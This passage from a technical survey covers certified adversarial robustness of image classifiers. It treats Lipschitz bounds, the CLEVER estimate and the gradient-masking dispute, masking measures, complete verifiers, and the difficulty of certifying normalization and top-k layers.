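A small upper bound on the slope over the whole region around the data is therefore evidence of robustness, while a small gradient at the data is not. With such a bound, even a heavily saturated model can have a certified radius close to the true distance to the decision boundary.

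With more than two classes, m is the gap between the top two logits. If L limits how far the logit vector can move per unit of input change, the certified Euclidean radius is m/(√2 · L). *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) shows why the gap alone is uninformative about robustness. On one CIFAR-10 photograph, an ordinary 56-layer residual network had a gap of 10.2, but an input change of about 0.07 was enough to close it. A network built to have L = 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24, which corresponds to a gap of only 0.34.

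### CLEVER

For most trained networks L is unknown. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, proposed estimating it from sampled gradients. Their score, CLEVER, works as follows for each wrong class:

1. Pick 1,024 random points within a distance of 5 of the image.
2. At each point, compute the length of the gradient of the gap between the predicted class's logit and the wrong class's logit. Keep the largest of the 1,024 lengths.
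3. Repeat this 500 times to get 500 maxima.
4. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the maxima and use its upper end point as L.
5. Divide the gap at the original image by L, and cap the result at 5.

Step 4 relies on extreme value theory. If the distribution of the largest of many independent samples converges to a stable form, that form belongs to one of three families. Only the reverse Weibull family has a finite upper limit, so it suits a slope that has a maximum. Fitting it to the steepest sampled slopes gives an estimate of the maximum slope.

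The table compares average CLEVER scores with the average Euclidean distances that a Carlini–Wagner attack found.

| Network | CLEVER | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, ordinary | 0.721 | 1.500 |
| Digits, distilled | 0.865 | 1.548 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 0.072 | 0.195 |
| CIFAR-10, distilled | 0.130 | 0.285 |

On average, the CLEVER scores, which are estimated lower bounds, were below the upper bounds found by the attack, as they should be. The scores were less reliable for individual images. For Inception-v3, an ImageNet network, the score exceeded the distance to a known adversarial example on up to 25% of images, so it was not a valid lower bound for those images.

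Weng and colleagues took distilled networks' higher CLEVER scores as evidence that distillation works. Softmax saturation can't explain the higher scores, because CLEVER is a ratio computed from logits, and enlarging them all by the same factor doesn't change it. But the scores rose by 20% on digits and 81% on CIFAR-10, while the attack distances rose by only 3% and 46%. The attack figures are closer to the label-only measurements in the previous section, so the CLEVER scores probably overstate the gain.

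The choice of sampling region may contribute to such errors. In 3,072 dimensions, nearly all of a ball's volume is close to its surface, so practically every sample is more than 4.95 away from the photograph. The adversarial examples are about 0.2 away, so the estimate depends on slopes far outside the region that contains them.

### The dispute over masking

Goodfellow objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound" and that gradient masking makes CLEVER's estimate too high. When the staircase function from the first section is placed in front of a network, almost every sampled slope is zero. CLEVER applies only to Lipschitz continuous functions, which cannot jump, so Goodfellow also described a version of the staircase that replaces each jump with a short, steep ramp.

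In the two-input example, suppose the ramps take up one ten-millionth of each input's range. In about 90% of runs, all 512,000 samples would miss every ramp, and CLEVER would return its maximum score of 5, although the true distance is still about 1. A certificate that used the ramps' actual slope would be tiny but correct.

Goodfellow added that saturated sigmoids can have the same effect when their gradients round to zero, and that CLEVER gives no warning when this happens.

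Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) replied in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, pointing out that CLEVER avoids the saturated softmax by using logits and arguing that its random samples are likely to escape small regions of masked gradients. For layers with no useful derivative, they adopted BPDA, with the identity as the substitute. This requires full knowledge of the network, and they said CLEVER was intended for that setting.

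Tests of the extension used a 121-layer ImageNet network. For the easiest wrong class, the average score was 0.142 without preprocessing, 0.102 when each colour channel had only eight brightness levels, and 0.115 with JPEG compression. Masking would have raised the scores, so BPDA prevented the error Goodfellow described.

However, the reply doesn't restore the guarantee. With eight brightness levels, a tiny change to a pixel at the edge of a level changes the network's input by about an eighth of the full range. So the real function has no finite Lipschitz constant, and its boundary distance could be well below the score. Using logits also doesn't address saturated units in hidden layers, such as those in Nayebi and Ganguli's networks.

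BPDA also makes the score depend on the substitute. For a hard threshold at 1, the smooth substitute from the section on BPDA has a slope at the cut-off of about 13 with a width of 0.02 and about 25.5 with a width of 0.01. If that threshold dominated the estimate, halving the width would nearly halve the score.

More samples don't help with a winner-take-all layer either, because no sampled gradient includes the jump in the score when the winner changes. In the earlier two-unit example, the score was 2 and its slope was either 2 or 3, depending on which unit won. CLEVER would estimate a distance of 2/3, about 94 times the true distance of 0.007.

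CLEVER's sampling can be accurate on well-behaved networks. *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022) compared the sampled estimates of L with those from a method that guarantees its results, and found them about 1% too low on average. But at one point in the training of a 3,000-neuron network, CLEVER estimated L at about 127, when its estimates at every other point were below 4. Only the guaranteed method could show that this was an error.

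### Measuring the extent of masking

Other measurements aim to detect masking instead of estimating distance. In *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, Gomes tested five of them on CIFAR-10 networks:

- the length of the input gradient
- the cosine similarity between the changes that FGSM and PGD make
- the average cosine similarity between PGD's changes at successive steps
- the error when a straight-line approximation predicts a logit at a nearby point
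- the similarity between the gradient at the image and the gradient at the boundary point that DeepFool finds

The second and third measures most closely tracked the gap between a network's accuracy under FGSM and its accuracy under stronger attacks. The DeepFool measure did worst. The table shows some of the results at a max-norm limit of 8/255. Feature Scatter is a published defence.

| Network | FGSM accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy | Gradient length | FGSM–PGD similarity |
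|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 43.0% | 0% | 0.068 | 0.06 |
| Trained on PGD examples | 35.0% | 27.5% | 0.020 | 0.72 |
| Trained on FGSM examples (limit 16/255) | 77.0% | 0% | 0.742 | 0.07 |
| Feature Scatter | 71.5% | 39.0% | 0.021 | 0.48 |

The FGSM-trained network masks its gradients, but they are 36 times longer than those of the PGD-trained network. Its loss rises steeply close to the image and then falls again, so a single large step overshoots. Saturated networks also mask their gradients, but theirs are short, so gradient length alone can't show whether a network is masking.

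The FGSM–PGD similarity clearly separates the two adversarially trained networks. But the ordinary network has the lowest similarity, and PGD defeats it easily. A low value shows that the gradient's direction changes quickly, which doesn't necessarily stop an attack with many steps. Gomes recommends comparing each network with a robust one of the same architecture.

A high value can also be misleading if both attacks fail in the same way. In the two-unit sparse coding example, FGSM and PGD without a random start would both change only x₁, so their similarity would be 1, even though the nearest boundary point lies mostly in the direction of x₂.

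### Bounds that hold everywhere

The simplest guaranteed upper bound on a network's Lipschitz constant is the product of its layers' constants. With Euclidean distances, a linear layer's constant is the largest singular value of its weight matrix, which is the most the matrix can stretch any input. The constant is 1 for a ReLU or tanh and 0.25 for a sigmoid.

The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is usually far larger than the network's true constant because different layers stretch different directions. Suppose one layer multiplies x₁ by 10 and x₂ by 0.1, and the next does the reverse. Together they leave the input unchanged, so the true constant is 1, but the product is 100.

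Restricting the input region gives tighter Lipschitz bounds. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) works through the network layer by layer, calculating the range of inputs each unit can receive and the resulting range of slopes. If a sigmoid's input stays between 5 and 10, its slope is at most about 0.0066, compared with a maximum of 0.25 over all inputs. A saturated layer can therefore have a legitimately small Lipschitz constant within that region.

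The exact Lipschitz constant can be computed for small ReLU networks. *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (2020) formulates the problem as a mixed-integer program and proves that even approximating the constant is hard in general. *LipBaB* (2021) finds the exact constant for any of the usual norms by repeatedly splitting the problem into smaller cases.

A verifier can instead determine directly whether any input in the region gets a different label, without using a Lipschitz constant. As *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes, leading verifiers first calculate linear upper and lower bounds on the outputs. If the bounds are too loose to decide, the verifier divides the region or splits the problem by whether a particular ReLU is on or off. It continues until it has proved every case or found a counterexample. Masked gradients cannot cause a false proof, but the number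 of cases can become unmanageable. Complete verification is NP-complete for ReLU networks, so no known method is fast in every case.

Even a certificate can be wrong because of rounding or a programming error. The power method, a common way to find a matrix's largest singular value, approaches it from below, so stopping early makes L too small and the certified radius too large. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) found another fault in an existing certifier, which added a small constant to avoid dividing by zero. For a layer whose true constant was 10⁻⁵, the certifier returned 9.43 × 10⁻⁶, enough to make the certified radius 6% too large. Brau and colleagues report that the same research found a much worse case, in which a faulty certifier approved 98.42% of MNIST test images at a Euclidean distance of 1.58 despite adversarial examples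 within that distance.

### Why these layers are hard to certify

A single layer normalization can magnify a change by up to about 316 times when the constant added to the variance is 10⁻⁵, a common setting. Multiplying this bound across 12 layers gives a Lipschitz bound of about 10³⁰, which makes the certified radius too small to be useful.

Bounding the slope only near the input helps, but division can still make the estimated output range too wide. For example, when x is within 0.5 of (2, 1), the numerator of s/(1 + ‖x‖) ranges from 2.5 to 7.5 and the divisor from 2.74 to 3.74. Treating them as independent gives an output range of 0.67 to 2.74. The actual range is about 0.89 to 2.04, because s and the divisor tend to rise together. The estimated range is almost twice as wide as the actual one, and later layers can widen it further.

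Layer normalization helps a verifier by limiting the size of its outputs. Before any learned scaling, the d outputs have a mean of zero and a mean square of at most 1. If one output is z, the others must add up to −z. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) shows that, combined with the limit on the mean square, this keeps the size of z to at most √(d − 1). With 768 units the limit is about 27.7, however uncertain the layer's input. This is much larger than typical outputs, but it stops the calculated ranges from growing without end.

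*LipShiFT* (2025) instead replaces the normalizing layer in a vision transformer with CenterNorm, which subtracts the mean but does not divide by the standard deviation. CenterNorm's Lipschitz constant is at most d/(d − 1), which is very close to 1 for large d. This makes certification easier, but it removes the division that defines a normalizing layer. Standard attention layers also have no finite Lipschitz constant, and Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at distances comparable to those for convolutional networks.

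Top-k layers are harder still, because their outputs can jump, and a jump has no finite slope. A ReLU whose input is between −0.01 and 0.01 has an output between 0 and 0.01, but a k-WTA unit with an activation near 1 could output either 0 or about 1 if it might or might not be among the winners. A wide layer may have many such units for every image. The encoder-gap certificate for sparse coding avoids the problem by requiring most inactive units to be far enough from their threshold to stay inactive.

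Competition between activations doesn't always make a layer's output discontinuous. GroupSort, an activation function used in certifiable networks, sorts small groups of activations and outputs all of them in order. Two activations are equal at the point where their order changes, so the output is continuous, unlike that of a k-WTA layer, and the Lipschitz constant is 1.

### Exponential growth with batch normalization

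Batch normalization should be the easiest of these layers to certify, because its scaling is fixed at test time. *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization*, by Soleymani, Daneshmand and colleagues, proves that if networks instead recompute the normalization for each batch, their Lipschitz constants can grow exponentially with depth, even when every weight matrix is orthogonal and so preserves lengths.

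In the proof, the input is a matrix with one row for each example in the batch and one column for each feature. Each layer multiplies this matrix by an orthogonal weight matrix, then rescales every column to length 1.

Suppose there are two features whose columns point in almost the same direction, and each layer mixes them with a rotation of 30 degrees. After rescaling, the tangent of the angle between the columns exactly doubles. After 20 layers, a tangent of one millionth has therefore grown to about 1, an angle of roughly 46 degrees. Columns that start out exactly parallel stay parallel, so a batch with parallel columns and a batch that initially differed from it by about a millionth now differ by an amount comparable to their own size.

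The general proof has the same structure:

1. Start with a matrix that has one nearly redundant direction, and a second matrix that lacks this direction entirely. The distance between them is exponentially small.
2. At each layer, choose an orthogonal matrix that makes the first matrix's columns more nearly perpendicular by at least a fixed factor. One must exist, because a random choice achieves this on average.
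3. After enough layers, the first matrix has no weak directions left. The second still lacks one, because neither step in a layer can create a new direction.
4. The outputs are therefore a fixed distance apart, although the inputs were almost identical.

A linear classifier whose boundary lies halfway between the two outputs gives them different labels. The original batch then has a comfortable margin, but its distance to the decision boundary shrinks exponentially with depth. The result also holds with mean subtraction and with ReLUs.

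Soleymani and colleagues built networks of this kind with two features. The separation between the special pair grew exponentially, as predicted, but the median and 95th percentile for small random changes stayed nearly flat.

They also tested batch-normalized networks, including a 56-layer residual network trained on CIFAR-10, on images with added noise. Noise that stayed within the directions already present in the image's pixel matrix did less harm than independent per-pixel noise of the same total size. On two sets of small grayscale images, networks with batch normalization often lost accuracy more suddenly than matched networks without it.

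These experiments fit the theory only loosely. Adding the same random offsets to every row or column was also more harmful than noise within the existing directions, though it often left the image's effective number of directions unchanged or reduced it. The theorem is about a matrix of examples, while the experiments changed the pixel matrix of a single image. A trained network also normally uses fixed averages at test time, so it no longer performs the repeated rescaling that the proof relies on.

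Even where the theorem applies, a large Lipschitz constant doesn't determine an input's distance to the boundary. The steepest slope may be far from that input, or may not move the score across the boundary. For example, the scores s and tanh(20s) have constants of 5 and 100 but the same boundary. A large constant makes the certificate weak, but only an adversarial example can show that the input is vulnerable. For batch normalization, that evidence comes from direct attacks, such as those by Galloway and colleagues and by Benz and colleagues.
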